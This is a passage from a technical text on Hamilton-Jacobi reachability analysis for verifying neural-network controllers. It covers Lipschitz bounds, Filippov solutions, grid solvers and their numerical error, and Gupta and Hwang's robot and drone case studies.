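Such a bound turns a value into a safe neighbourhood. If $V^\pi(x)$ is positive, no state within a distance of $V^\pi(x)/\mathrm{Lip}(V^\pi)$ can be in the tube. In the undisturbed scalar example, $V^\pi(0.6)=0.761$ and the true Lipschitz constant is 7.39, so the neighbourhood extends $0.103$ to each side. On the right it ends exactly at the edge of the tube, $0.703$. (Steepness also affects the accuracy of a numerical solution on a grid.)

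The bound $L=L_x+L_uL_\pi$ is much looser here. The drift contributes 1 and the network 2, so $L=3$, the bound on the slope is $e^6\approx403$, and the guaranteed neighbourhood shrinks to $0.002$. The sum is too large because it adds the magnitudes of the two slopes even where they have opposite signs. Near zero, the network counteracts the drift, and the closed loop has slope $1-2=-1$. Further out, the network is flat and the slope is $1$. The closed loop therefore has Lipschitz constant 1, which gives the correct $e^2$.

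Even the exact Lipschitz constant can mislead, because it treats trajectories that converge quickly in the same way as trajectories that separate quickly. The *one-sided* Lipschitz constant is the smallest $\mu$ for which

$$(g(x)-g(y))\cdot(x-y)\le\mu\,|x-y|^2$$

for all pairs of states, where $g$ is the closed-loop velocity. The left side is half the rate at which the squared distance between the two trajectories changes, so distances grow by at most $e^{\mu(T-t)}$. A disturbance that adds to the velocity cancels in the difference. We can therefore replace $e^{LT}$ by $e^{\mu T}$ in the bound on $V^\pi$, or by 1 if $\mu$ is negative, because the minimum over time includes the start.

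Raising the network's gain from 2 to $k$, while keeping its output between $-0.5$ and $0.5$, gives the closed loop a slope of $1-k$ near zero, so its Lipschitz constant grows without limit as $k$ increases. The one-sided Lipschitz constant stays at 1, the closed loop's slope where the network's output is flat. The value function is the same for every $k$ above 1, because the system still moves inward from every state with $|x|<0.5$ and escapes along the same path from each state with $|x|>0.5$.

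If the network's sign is reversed, so that $\pi(x)$ is $+2x$, clipped as before, the closed loop has slope 3 near zero and the one-sided constant is 3. For $|x|$ below about $0.0006$, the value function is $2-403|x|$, so the pessimistic bound is now exact. With a gain of 100 instead of 2, the only safe states are those within about $10^{-20}$ of zero. A bound that uses only the magnitude of the network's slope is the same for this controller as for the stabilizing one.

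With several state variables, $\mu$ also depends on how we measure distance. Bouchut, James and Mancini show in *Uniqueness and weak stability for multi-dimensional transport equations with one-sided Lipschitz coefficient* that the one-sided condition is equivalent to a bound on the symmetric part of the Jacobian, the matrix of slopes of $g$. Suppose the taxiing aircraft turns at a rate of $-k$ times its offset $p$. At small headings $\theta$, $\dot p\approx5\theta$ and $\dot\theta=-kp$, so the largest eigenvalue of the symmetric part is $|5-k|/2$. For $k>5$ this grows with the gain $k$, even though the aircraft only weaves about the centreline. If we replace the heading by $\varphi=\sqrt{5/k}\,\theta$, the equations become $\dot p=\omega\varphi$ and $\dot\varphi=-\omega p$ with $\omega=\sqrt{5k}$, and the one-sided constant is zero at every gain. A large $\mu$ may therefore reflect a poor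 choice of units.

### Bounding the slope of a trained network

The steepest slope of a two-neuron network is easy to read off, but computing the exact Lipschitz constant of larger networks is NP-hard (Xu and Sivaranjani, 2025, *ECLipsE-Gen-Local*), so no known method is fast on every network. The simplest upper bound is the product of the weight matrices' norms, which *The multiplicative Lipschitz bound as an inductive bias* (2026) calls the trivial bound. In the scalar example, the two layers have norms $\sqrt8$ and $\sqrt2$, so the bound is 4, twice the true slope, because it doesn't account for the second neuron cancelling the first.

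LipSDP, which Fazlyab and colleagues introduced in 2019, recovers some of this lost information. *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (2026), a review of such methods, describes how it replaces each activation function by quadratic constraints. For a ReLU neuron, let $\delta v$ be the change in its input between two states and $\delta z$ the change in its output. The output changes in the same direction as the input and by no more, so $\delta z(\delta v-\delta z)\ge0$. LipSDP searches for non-negative weights on these inequalities that prove a bound on the output of the whole network. For the scalar network, a weight of 2 on each inequality is enough:

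$$4\,\delta x^2-\delta\pi^2-2\sum_{i=1}^{2}\delta z_i(2\,\delta x-\delta z_i)=(2\,\delta x-\delta z_1-\delta z_2)^2.$$

The right side is a square and the sum on the left cannot be negative, so $\delta\pi^2\le4\,\delta x^2$. This proves the exact constant, 2. In larger networks, a semidefinite program (a convex optimization problem over matrices) finds the weights, which must form a diagonal matrix. *A Scalable Approach for Safe and Robust Learning via Lipschitz-Constrained Networks* (2025) notes counterexamples to the original version, which allowed a full matrix.

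The table shows how errors in the network's slope affect the two-second bound on $V^\pi$, whose true slope is 7.39.

| Estimate used | Closed-loop constant | Bound on the slope of $V^\pi$ |
|---|---|---|
| Product of weight norms, added to the drift | $1+4=5$ | 22,026 |
| Exact network slope (LipSDP), added to the drift | $1+2=3$ | 403 |
| One-sided constant of the whole loop | 1 | 7.39 |

LipSDP requires much more computation as layers are added. Xu and Sivaranjani's earlier ECLipsE algorithms split the problem into a sequence of small ones, one per layer, so the computation grows only in proportion to the depth. A faster variant uses closed-form solutions but gives looser bounds. Their newer algorithms restrict the input to a ball and use the tighter slope limits that hold for each neuron on that ball. As the ball shrinks, the bound approaches the norm of the network's Jacobian at the centre.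 That norm alone is not a safe bound, since the network may be steeper a short distance away.

Local bounds suit reachability because different trajectories pass through different parts of the network. In the scalar example, every trajectory that fails stays beyond $|x|=0.5$, where the network is flat, so a bound for that region adds nothing to the drift and gives the correct $e^2$. But according to *The multiplicative Lipschitz bound as an inductive bias*, local bounds obtained by bound propagation, which computes guaranteed limits layer by layer, become uninformative on large regions.

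A better estimate of the network's slope does not fix the loss of sign in the second row of the table. In *Scalable Incremental Robustness Analysis of Neural Network Feedback Systems*, Wang, Seiler and colleagues (2026) identify the same weakness in tests that summarize a network by one global number, because these tests discard the coupling between the network and the system it controls. Their method keeps some of that coupling for linear systems in discrete time, using matrix inequalities whose size depends only on the last two layers. It bounds how strongly the control loop amplifies differences between the input signals of two trajectories. This amplification is closely related to the slope of $V^\pi$, but the method does not bound that slope directly.

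### Jumps, sliding and splitting

An argmax controller has no finite Lipschitz constant, because its command jumps across any surface where the two highest scores tie. If the trajectory crosses such a surface at an angle, $V^\pi$ stays continuous but gains a kink there, because the saltation matrix is no longer the identity. The correction to the identity contains the factor $1/(n^\top f^-)$, so for the same jump in velocity, it becomes ten times as large if the trajectory's speed perpendicular to the surface is a tenth as large.

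Trajectories do not always cross a surface where the network's command jumps. Suppose the taxiing aircraft has only two commands, a left and a right turn at 0.1 radians per second, and the network chooses left when $s=p+10\theta$ is positive and right when it is negative. Then $\dot s=5\sin\theta-1$ on the positive side and $5\sin\theta+1$ on the negative side. When $|\sin\theta|<0.2$, the command on each side drives the state back to the surface $s=0$, so the state cannot leave the surface, even though neither command alone would keep it there.

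The usual definition of a trajectory in this situation comes from A. F. Filippov, whose paper on such equations appeared in English in 1964. As Cortés explains, Filippov replaces the single velocity at $x$ with a set $F(x)$, which contains all averages of the velocities found arbitrarily close to $x$, leaving out exceptional states that fill no volume. Away from a jump, this set contains only the ordinary velocity, but on a switching surface it contains every weighted average of the velocities on either side. A *Filippov solution* is a continuous path whose velocity belongs to this set at almost every moment.

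For the aircraft, the only average that keeps $s$ at zero is a turn rate of $-0.5\sin\theta$. The aircraft then *slides* along the surface, where $p=-10\theta$. At small headings this gives $\dot p\approx-p/2$, so the aircraft returns smoothly to the centreline, although the network never outputs such a gentle turn rate.

A digital controller only approximates this path, because it reads the state at intervals and holds its command in between. It therefore overshoots the surface and switches back and forth. Wang, Cohen and colleagues describe the same chatter in safety filters that override a controller at the edge of the safe set. Filippov's sliding motion is an idealization for very fast switching. In the scalar system with commands of $\pm0.5$, a controller that updates every tenth of a second can overshoot zero by about $0.05$, which an analysis based on Filippov solutions omits.

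The problem is more serious if the scalar controller instead pushes away from zero at full strength, which makes the closed loop $\dot x=x+0.5\,\mathrm{sign}(x)$. A system that starts at zero can go left, go right or stay there, and all three are Filippov solutions. Cortés gives the same example without the drift. A state on a switching surface like this has no unique future, and two states on opposite sides of it separate however close together they start.

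Cortés also states a test for uniqueness. For two smooth regions with a smooth surface between them, each starting state has a unique Filippov solution if, at every point of the surface, at least one of the two velocities points across it into the other region. For an argmax controller, the surface is where two scores are equal, and the gradient of their difference is normal to it, so an engineer can check the condition with two dot products at each point. The test does not cover the corners that ReLU scores create in the surface, or any states where three commands tie.

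### Solutions of the equation when the policy jumps

A stronger result holds where the one-sided constant is finite. The Filippov solution is then unique and Lipschitz in the starting state, with the same exponential bound as before. Convergent jumps, such as a controller that switches from $+0.5$ to $-0.5$ as $x$ passes zero from left to right, do not increase the constant. *Transport equations and flows with one-sided Lipschitz velocity fields* (Lions and Seeger, 2023) starts from this result, which was proved earlier, and shows that the pure advection equation, without the term $l-V$, has a unique viscosity solution, which is the final data carried back along the trajectories.

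The definition of a viscosity solution has to allow for the jump. On a switching surface, $\nabla V\cdot g$ has several limiting values. The inequality for functions touching $V$ from above uses the largest, and the one for functions touching from below uses the smallest. Without these conditions on the surface, a function can satisfy the equation everywhere else and still be the wrong solution. Lions and Seeger show this with $\dot x=-\mathrm{sign}(x)$, which moves the state to zero at unit speed and holds it there. If the final data are $|x|$, the correct solution is the remaining distance, $\max\{0,\,|x|-(T-t)\}$. The function $|x|-(T-t)$ also satisfies the equation everywhere except at $x=0$, but assigns negative distances to states near zero.

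This theory excludes some well-behaved controllers. Bouchut and colleagues show that, under the one-sided condition, the velocity may jump only at right angles to the switching surface, and only in the direction that brings trajectories together. In the two-command aircraft example, only the heading component of the velocity jumps, but the surface $p+10\theta=0$ is not at right angles to the heading axis, so the condition fails even where the aircraft slides along the surface in an orderly way. A skewed measure of distance can make the condition hold for one flat surface, but not for two surfaces with different tilts when the command affects only the heading. Cortés's test, which depends only on the direction of crossing, is often more useful for such policies.

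For safety analysis, there is a cautious option that does not require uniqueness. It lets an adversary choose any velocity in Filippov's set:

$$H_F(x,\nabla V)=\min_{v\in F(x)}\nabla V\cdot v=\min_{i\in I(x)}\min_d\ \nabla V\cdot f(x,u_i,d).$$

Here $I(x)$ is the set of commands that tie for the best score at $x$, and $F(x)$ includes the velocities under every possible disturbance. The second equality holds because a linear function over the averages of a set of velocities is smallest at one of those velocities. The solver therefore only has to try each tied command. Where no commands tie, $H_F$ is the ordinary closed-loop Hamiltonian.

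The corresponding value function is the lowest value of $l$ over all Filippov solutions. If it is positive, every Filippov solution is safe, however the software breaks ties. When the trajectory is unique, considering the worst case does not make the result more conservative. At a convergent surface, the adversary can choose a velocity that points off the surface, but the velocity on the other side immediately brings the system back.

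At a surface where trajectories split, the value function can be discontinuous. This happens in the earlier example, $\dot x=x+0.5\,\mathrm{sign}(x)$, if only the right-hand limit counts as failure, so that $l=2-x$. A trajectory that starts just left of zero moves away from the limit, so $l$ is lowest at the start and the value is about 2. A trajectory that starts just right of zero reaches $0.5e^2-0.5\approx3.19$ after two seconds, so the value is about $-1.19$. At zero, the adversary chooses to go right, so the value is also about $-1.19$. The tube therefore includes its edge, but the value drops from about 2 to $-1.19$ there without passing through zero.

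The value function can also be discontinuous at states far from any tie, if their trajectories later reach a splitting surface or graze a switching surface. In the grazing case, one trajectory just misses the surface while its neighbour crosses it and receives a different command. The theorem of Hirsch and colleagues does not apply to such a value function because it concerns continuous solutions. A large positive value also does not guarantee that nearby states are safe. In the example, a state one millionth to the left of zero has a value of 2, but the tube begins one millionth away.

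## Solving the closed-loop equation on a grid, and what the result guarantees

Unlike the scalar example, the taxiing aircraft has no one-line formula for its value function $V$, so a solver stores $V$ at grid points and works backwards from the final time in small steps.

### One backward step

The solver first runs the network once at every grid point $x_j$ and stores the closed-loop velocity $g=f(x_j,\pi(x_j))$. Because the policy is fixed, it never needs the network again. It then sets $V=l$ everywhere and repeats one update until it reaches the start of the horizon:

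$$V_j^{\text{new}}=\min\Big\{\,l_j,\ \ V_j+\Delta t\sum_i |g_i|\,\frac{V_{j,i}-V_j}{h_i}\Big\}.$$

Here $h_i$ is the grid spacing in direction $i$, and $V_{j,i}$ is the value at the next grid point on the side the system is moving towards. This is an *upwind* scheme, which takes each slope from the side the information comes from, and in a backward calculation that is the side ahead of the system.

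With $c_i=\Delta t\,|g_i|/h_i$, the second term in the minimum equals

$$\Big(1-\sum_i c_i\Big)V_j+\sum_i c_i\,V_{j,i}.$$

This is a weighted average of stored values as long as no weight is negative, which requires

$$\Delta t\sum_i\frac{|g_i|}{h_i}\le 1$$

at every grid point. Within this limit the scheme is *monotone*: raising a stored value can never lower a new one. With a larger time step the weight on $V_j$ becomes negative, and small errors can grow from step to step.

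Falcone and Ferretti (2016), in *Numerical methods for Hamilton–Jacobi type equations*, derive a time-step limit half as large for upwind schemes with a general convex Hamiltonian. In that case, the direction of travel depends on the slope of $V$, which the solver is still computing. With a fixed policy and no disturbance, the stored velocities already give the direction, so the solver can take the full step.

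### The time step for the taxiing aircraft

Chakraborty and Bansal used 101 grid points per axis for offsets of $\pm11$ m, runway positions from 100 to 250 m and headings of $\pm28$ degrees (about $\pm0.49$ radians). Lin and colleagues used the same grid with a horizon of 20 seconds. If the position estimates are exact, the steering law is $u=\tan(-0.013\,p-0.44\,\theta)$, with angles in radians. Chakraborty and Bansal print the first gain as $-0.74$ because they measure angles in degrees. The largest command on the grid is $\tan(0.359)\approx0.375$ radians per second, in the corners where offset and heading error have the same sign.

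| State variable | Largest speed | Grid spacing | Speed divided by spacing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offset $p$ | 2.35 m/s | 0.22 m | 10.7 per second |
| Distance $y$ | 5 m/s | 1.5 m | 3.3 per second |
| Heading $\theta$ | 0.375 rad/s | 0.0098 rad | 38.3 per second |

The last column adds up to 52.3 per second, so the time step can be at most $0.019$ seconds, and covering 20 seconds takes about 1,050 steps. With about 1.03 million grid points, the computation needs roughly a billion updates but only a million network evaluations. Lin and colleagues needed at most 2 seconds on a graphics processor for each value function.

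The heading accounts for almost three quarters of the total. Its contribution depends on how large the network's commands are, not on how steeply they change. The two-command controller from the previous section would allow steps about twice as long, even though it jumps between $-0.1$ and $+0.1$ radians per second.

The edges of the grid can also cause errors. Over the 20-second horizon the aircraft travels almost 100 metres, so it can pass the end of the grid at 250 metres if it starts beyond the 150-metre mark. Solvers usually extrapolate $V$ past the edge. This is harmless with the steering law above, which ignores $y$, but it can give wrong values for a camera network whose commands change along the runway, because the extrapolation uses no information about the runway beyond the grid.

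### Numerical dissipation

Averaging neighbouring values blurs $V$. For a single state variable, expanding the update in powers of $h$ shows that the upwind scheme behaves as if the equation had an extra smoothing term,

$$\frac{|g|\,h}{2}\,(1-c)\,V_{xx}.$$

This effect, called *numerical dissipation*, lowers ridges in $V$, which is conservative, but it also fills in valleys, which is dangerous because the failures are there. A smaller time step makes $c$ smaller and the dissipation stronger.

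Suppose a rover drives straight at 1 metre per second towards an obstacle 0.2 metres wide, starting 2.5 metres from its centre. With $l$ as the signed distance to the obstacle and a horizon of 2.5 seconds, the true value is $-0.1$, since the rover ends at the centre of the obstacle. Let the grid spacing be 0.1 metres and the time step 0.05 seconds, half the limit. Each update then averages a grid point with the next one along, as if a coin toss decided at each step whether the rover advances 0.1 metres or stays where it is. After 50 tosses it has covered 2.5 metres on average, but it often falls short. The computed value is the average over all these outcomes, $+0.04$, so the solver wrongly classifies the starting state as safe.

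With a horizon of 3 seconds, the computed value at the same state is about $-0.08$, so here the error affects only the far end of the tube. When the motion is diagonal to the grid, the blurring also acts sideways, and extending the horizon no longer removes it, so a narrow obstacle's tube can fade out with distance.

Most toolboxes use the *Lax-Friedrichs* scheme, which also handles disturbances. It evaluates the Hamiltonian at the average of the slopes on the two sides, $p^-$ and $p^+$, and adds the smoothing explicitly:

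$$\hat H=H_\pi\Big(x,\tfrac{p^-+p^+}{2}\Big)+\sum_i\alpha_i\,\frac{p_i^+-p_i^-}{2}.$$

Each $\alpha_i$ must be at least the largest speed in direction $i$. If there is no disturbance and $\alpha_i=|g_i|$ at every point, the method reduces to the upwind scheme. The simplest version uses one $\alpha_i$ for the whole grid, so it blurs the solution along the heading direction everywhere as if the aircraft were turning at $0.375$ radians per second, even near the centreline, where the command is close to zero.

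Weekly and Bayen (2026), in *Online Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Onboard the Robot Control Loop*, describe the standard remedy, a fifth-order method named WENO5. It estimates each slope from six neighbouring cells, so $p^-$ and $p^+$ are almost equal wherever $V$ is smooth, which leaves little dissipation there. They combine it with a third-order time-stepping method and keep the time step at 0.75 of the limit, which would take about 1,400 steps for the aircraft.

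### How fast the error shrinks

Crandall and Lions (1984), in *Two approximations of solutions of Hamilton-Jacobi equations*, proved the classical error estimate. As Falcone and Ferretti state it, a monotone and consistent scheme satisfies

$$|V_j^n-V(x_j,t_n)|\le C\sqrt{\Delta t}$$

at every grid point, provided that the ratio of grid spacing to time step stays fixed. Consistent means that the numerical Hamiltonian equals the true one when all the slopes it uses agree.

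That theorem concerns Hamiltonians that depend only on the gradient. A closed-loop Hamiltonian also depends on the state, through the network. Souganidis (1983), in *Approximation Schemes for Viscosity Solutions of Hamilton-Jacobi Equations*, proves the same square-root rate for this case under the condition

$$|H(x,p)-H(y,p)|\le K\,(1+|p|)\,|x-y|.$$

A Lipschitz closed loop satisfies the theorem's condition, with $K$ equal to the loop's Lipschitz constant, but a loop with a discontinuous policy does not. The theorem also covers the tube equation if we write it as $V_t+\min\{0,H_\pi\}=0$, because capping the Hamiltonian at zero does not make it steeper.

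The coin tosses explain both the square root and the role of the solution's Lipschitz constant. Over a time $T$, the random steps spread the position by a distance of at most about $\sqrt{|g|\,h\,T}$. Moving that far changes $V$ by at most $\mathrm{Lip}(V)$ times the distance, so the error is at most of the order of

$$\mathrm{Lip}(V)\,\sqrt{|g|\,h\,T}.$$

The network therefore affects the error a second time, through the slope of $V$, which can grow exponentially with the horizon. The constant in Souganidis's proof also contains the solution's Lipschitz constant and a factor exponential in $T$.

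Halving an error bound proportional to the square root of the grid spacing requires cutting the spacing to a quarter. In three dimensions, that means 64 times as many grid points and four times as many time steps, or 256 times the work. Where $V$ is smooth, the error of a first-order scheme is proportional to the spacing, so halving it takes only 16 times the work.

Barles and Souganidis proved more generally that any monotone, stable and consistent scheme converges if the equation has a comparison principle. Their theorem, which Falcone and Ferretti also present, gives no rate of convergence. Recent methods still rely on it. For example, *Contract2Reach* (2026), which is aimed at high-dimensional problems, proves convergence by checking these conditions one by one.

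WENO5 gives some neighbouring values negative weights, so it is not monotone and neither theorem applies to it. It is still usually far more accurate than a monotone scheme on the same grid.

### What a finite grid leaves open

A tube computed on a grid is an approximation, as Chakraborty and Bansal call theirs, although Gupta and Hwang call theirs exact and Weekly and Bayen write of certified tubes. Tabbara, Badr and Sibai (2025), in *A Quantitative Approach to Reach-Avoid Reachability Analysis for Discrete-Time Nonlinear Control Systems*, point out that grid solvers generally do not account for discretization error, so the computed set may be too large or too small. Convergence means that this error vanishes as the grid spacing goes to zero, but it does not establish on which side of the true boundary the computed one lies for a given grid.

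In the undisturbed scalar example, the numerical error is on the unsafe side. With a spacing of 0.1 and 30 time steps, the upwind scheme keeps $V$ a straight line beyond $x=0.5$ and multiplies its slope by $1+\Delta t$ at each step. After two seconds the slope is $-(1+\tfrac1{15})^{30}\approx-6.93$ instead of $-e^2\approx-7.39$, so the computed tube begins at $0.716$ instead of $0.703$. The computed tube therefore misses the state $x=0.71$, where the true value is $-0.05$ but the interpolated value is $+0.04$. A grid ten times as fine reduces the gap between the two boundaries from $0.013$ to $0.0013$, but the computed tube is still too small.

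An explicit error bound would solve this problem. If every computed value is within $\varepsilon$ of the truth, then states with values above $\varepsilon$ are safe, those below $-\varepsilon$ are unsafe, and the rest are undetermined. *HJ-Gauss* recommends reporting accuracy this way for its sampling-based method, over using an average error, which can look good because most states are far from the boundary. For grid methods, *$L^p$ Estimates for Numerical Approximation of Convex Hamilton-Jacobi Equations* (2025) gives separate estimates for the largest error and the average error, and only the estimate for the largest error can support a safety margin.

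The available bounds are too large. For the aircraft, the largest sideways speed gives a spread of $\sqrt{2.35\times0.22\times20}\approx3.2$ metres. Even with $\mathrm{Lip}(V)=1$, a margin of that size would take up a third of the distance from the centreline to the runway's edge.

Engineers therefore usually rely on refinement tests and comparisons between programs. *A Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Framework with Soft Constraints for Safety-Critical Systems* (2025) increases the grid from 50 to 300 points per axis and finds that the largest gap between two boundaries falls below the grid spacing. But both boundaries come from numerical solutions, so this test would not detect an error common to both. Weekly and Bayen find that their program agrees with an established one on eight test problems. This is good evidence against programming mistakes, but it is little evidence about the error of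 the numerical scheme, which is nearly the same in both programs.

None of these errors involves the network between grid points. Suppose three extra ReLU neurons raise the scalar controller's output by a narrow tent of height 0.5 between $x=0.7$ and $x=0.8$:

$$10\max(0,x-0.7)-20\max(0,x-0.75)+10\max(0,x-0.8).$$

The tent is zero at every point of the grid with spacing 0.1, so the solver stores the same velocities as before and returns the same tube. But the system now crosses this interval in $0.22$ seconds instead of $0.41$, and the true tube begins at $0.669$. From $x=0.7$ the system fails after $1.83$ seconds, although the computed value there is $+0.11$.

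### Bounding the policy over each cell

We can cover this gap by treating the network's variation within a cell as a disturbance. Take the cell around grid point $x_j$, which extends half a grid spacing in each direction, and find a box $U_j$ that contains every command the network issues there. If $L_\pi$ is the network's Lipschitz constant, one such box consists of all commands within

$$L_\pi\cdot\tfrac12\sqrt{\textstyle\sum_i h_i^2}$$

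of $\pi(x_j)$. Bound propagation, for example with CROWN, often gives a smaller box, because it uses the network's slopes on that cell only. For an argmax controller, $U_j$ is the list of commands that win anywhere in the cell. Then let an adversary choose from the box:

$$H_U(x,p)=\min_{u\in U_j}\min_d\ p\cdot f(x,u,d)\ \le\ H_\pi(x,p)\qquad\text{for every } x \text{ in the cell}.$$

On the border between cells, the adversary may use the boxes of both cells. By the comparison principle, a smaller Hamiltonian gives a smaller value function, so the resulting tube contains the true policy tube.

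Lin and colleagues bound the Hamiltonian this way to cover errors in the controller's state estimate. They do not apply the bound to variation between grid points; that use is an inference from their argument.

In the tent example, the boxes at $0.7$ and $0.8$ run from $-0.5$ to $0$. Solving the new equation exactly gives a tube that begins at $0.614$, which is cautious because the true tube begins at $0.669$. Smaller cells would narrow the difference. For the aircraft with exact position estimates, the command varies by at most $0.0041$ radians per second within half a cell, about 1 per cent of the maximum command. A steady disturbance of that size would push the aircraft about 0.3 metres off the centreline, slightly more than one grid cell.

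The repair is much harder with the camera network in the loop. The command then depends on a rendered image, so a bound would have to account for how the image changes with the aircraft's position as well as for the network's Lipschitz constant.

The repair also leaves the numerical error in place. In the rover example the velocity is constant, so the repair has no variation to add, and the solver still classifies the state 2.5 metres from the obstacle as safe. A *sound* result, one that never classifies an unsafe state as safe, needs a different update. Tabbara and colleagues provide one for discrete-time systems. They simulate one step from the centre of a cell and draw a ball around the end point, with a radius equal to the Lipschitz constant of the dynamics times the cell's largest half-width. Every state in the cell lands inside this ball. The lowest value among the cells the ball touches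 gives a lower bound on $V$ that holds on any grid. Their algorithm then splits the cells it cannot classify.

Their method is designed for choosing controls, but it should also work for a fixed policy if the radius uses the Lipschitz constant of the whole closed loop. A continuous-time loop would need a bound on the motion between steps as well. Very short steps would make the result useless. In $0.019$ seconds the aircraft moves sideways by at most a fifth of a cell, but the ball touches the neighbouring cells, so the danger zone can spread by a whole cell per step. Sound methods of this kind therefore work better with long steps, whereas the upwind scheme requires short ones.

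### Software and the cost of dimension

ToolboxLS, for MATLAB, is the oldest toolbox still in common use. Its helperOC extension adds functions for control problems, and BEACLS reimplements both in C++ with support for graphics processors. Weekly and Bayen list the newer alternatives: OptimizedDP, which runs on multi-core processors; hj_reachability, which is written in the Python framework JAX; and a simpler first-order version in PyTorch. They treat hj_reachability as the reference implementation.

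These programs can all handle a fixed network without a special mode. In helperOC, as Bansal and colleagues describe it, the function optCtrl supplies the best control at each grid point, but an engineer can make it return the stored network outputs instead. Gupta and Hwang adapted the toolbox in much this way.

Speed is no longer the main obstacle in low dimensions. Weekly and Bayen's own solver computes a standard three-dimensional pursuit problem in 9 milliseconds, and a four-dimensional one in 16. The four-dimensional grid has only 31 points per axis, however, because the number of points grows exponentially with the dimension. At 101 points per axis and 4 bytes per value, one copy of $V$ requires the following:

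| State variables | Grid points | Memory for one copy of $V$ |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10,201 | 41 kilobytes |
| 3 | 1.03 million | 4.1 megabytes |
| 4 | 104 million | 416 megabytes |
| 5 | 10.5 billion | 42 gigabytes |
| 6 | 1.06 trillion | 4.2 terabytes |

The network has to run at every grid point, which can take longer than solving the equation. For a wheeled robot with five state variables, Chakraborty and Bansal reduced the grid to 51 points on two axes and 21 on the other three, or 24 million in all. The calculation took 6.5 days, including 6 days to render images and run the network. At the same rate, rendering and running the network would take about seven years with 101 points on every axis.

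Gupta and Hwang note that helperOC has produced results for systems with ten state variables. Bansal and colleagues obtained such results for a quadrotor by splitting the dynamics into small subsystems and solving each on its own grid. This usually isn't possible with a fixed network, because if the network reads all ten variables, its command makes the motion of every subsystem depend on all of them, so none can be solved alone. One could treat the missing variables as disturbances, an approximation that Bansal and colleagues describe for other systems, but then the worst case includes commands that the network would never produce in that state.

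## Ground robot and drone: a learned controller on a learned model

A known formula gives the velocity of the taxiing aircraft, and only its controller is a neural network. In 2020, Gupta and Hwang applied Hamilton-Jacobi reachability to simulated robots whose controller and dynamics are both neural networks. To their knowledge, no one had computed a backward reachable tube over a neural network before.

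The ground robot and drone learn by *model-based reinforcement learning*. Each robot first moves under a randomly initialized policy $\pi$ and records each state, the action it took and the resulting change in state. A network $\hat f$ trains on these records to predict the change. The policy then trains on the network's predictions, the robot collects new records under the updated policy, and the cycle repeats until the policy stops improving.

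A tube computed from $\hat f$ alone would describe the model, which never matches the robot exactly. Gupta and Hwang allow for the difference by treating the model's error as a disturbance.

### The error box and its sign

They hold back some of the records as validation data, on which the network does not train, and compare the predicted changes with the actual ones. For each state variable $i$, they compute the standard deviation $\sigma_i$ of the errors and allow an error of up to $\bar d_i=3\sigma_i$ in either direction. The analysis then uses the dynamics

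$$\dot s=\hat f(s,\pi(s))+d,\qquad |d_i|\le\bar d_i.$$

Because the policy is fixed, the model only has to be accurate for the action $\pi(s)$ in each state, not for every action the robot could take. The network predicts the change over one sampling interval, but the equation uses a rate of change, so an engineer has to divide both the prediction and its error by the length of the interval. Gupta and Hwang do not report this length.

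The worst error has the closed form derived earlier for a disturbance that adds to the velocity. It adds $\sum_i|p_i|\bar d_i$ to the Hamiltonian for a goal, where it raises the value, and subtracts the same sum for an obstacle, where it lowers the value.

### A forward tube, then a backward tube

The safety check starts from a set $S_0$ of permitted initial states. Its first stage computes the *forward reachable tube*, which contains every state the robot can reach from $S_0$ within the horizon. If this tube does not intersect any obstacle, the policy is safe from every state in $S_0$ and the analysis ends.

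Otherwise, the second stage computes a backward tube from each obstacle. The states of $S_0$ that lie in any of these tubes are unsafe, and the rest are safe. An operator can still use an unsafe policy by starting the robot only from the safe states.

The forward tube needs its own equation, because its known data are at the start. Let $W$ be a function that is zero or negative on the states reached so far, and let $l_0$ describe $S_0$ in the same way. Then

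$$W_t+\max\Big\{0,\ \nabla W\cdot\hat f+\sum_i|W_{s_i}|\,\bar d_i\Big\}=0,\qquad W(s,0)=l_0(s).$$

If the model predicts that a robot on a line will stand still, and $S_0$ is the interval $|s|\le r$, the solution is $W=|s|-r-\bar d\,t$. The tube grows by $\bar d$ per second at each end, as it should if an unknown error of that size can push the robot either way.

| Tube | Sign of the error term | Effect of a larger error box |
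|---|---|---|
| Backward from a goal | plus | smaller tube |
| Backward from an obstacle | minus | larger tube |
| Forward from the initial states | plus | larger tube |

The forward and obstacle equations both enlarge their tubes, despite the opposite signs, because one runs forwards in time and the other backwards.

The backward tubes alone would settle whether the policy is safe, because for the same horizon and error box, the forward tube meets an obstacle exactly when that obstacle's backward tube meets $S_0$. The first stage is still useful because the forward tube covers all obstacles in one calculation. It also shows where the robot can go, which matters for a learned model because the error box only has to be valid in and just around that region.

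### The ground robot

The ground robot's state is its position $(x,y)$, and the policy sets its speed and direction. The robot starts within 0.7 units of the origin and has to reach a circle of radius 0.5 around $(6.0,4.5)$. Two rectangular obstacles are centred at $(1.5,4.5)$ and $(4.0,1.5)$.

Gupta and Hwang trained three models on different amounts of data. For each model, they took the policies from after 100, 300 and 600 training episodes.

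| Model | Training samples | Largest allowed error in $x$ ($3\sigma$) | Largest allowed error in $y$ ($3\sigma$) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 300 | 0.0034 | 0.0036 |
| 2 | 600 | 0.0014 | 0.0016 |
| 3 | 1,000 | 0.0009 | 0.0013 |

These errors are per step, and the adversary can push in the same direction at every step. If the control loop neither amplifies nor damps the errors, over 100 steps they can shift the robot in $x$ by up to 0.34 units with model 1 and up to 0.09 with model 3.

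All nine policies were unsafe, although their training had penalized collisions. In every case the forward tube intersected the second obstacle but not the first. This is unsurprising because a straight line from the origin to the centre of the goal passes 1.2 units from the centre of the second obstacle and 2.7 units from the centre of the first.

Since the robot is simulated, Gupta and Hwang could also compute forward tubes with the true dynamics, and these gave the same verdict for all nine policies. This agreement is weak evidence because none of the policies was safe, so a program that labeled every policy unsafe would have agreed just as often. The separate verdicts on the two obstacles are slightly better evidence because some of them were "safe."

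For the second stage, Gupta and Hwang compared the computed safe initial states with randomly sampled trajectories. Agreement was closest for model 1, and errors were small for most policies on the other two models. For model 3's least-trained policy, the method correctly found no safe initial states. They show these comparisons as plots, without percentages.

Neither more data for the model nor more training of the policy consistently enlarged the safe share of $S_0$. Surprisingly, the model with the largest errors gave the most accurate result. But each model had its own policies, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of the error box from that of the policy.

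### The drone

The drone's state is its three spatial coordinates, and its policy sets speed, heading and pitch. It takes off near the origin and flies past two cylinders to a box centred on $(3.8,4.5,4.5)$. The cylinders have radius 0.5 and height 6 and stand at $(2,4)$ and $(4,3)$. Gupta and Hwang trained one model on 1,000 samples and verified one policy.

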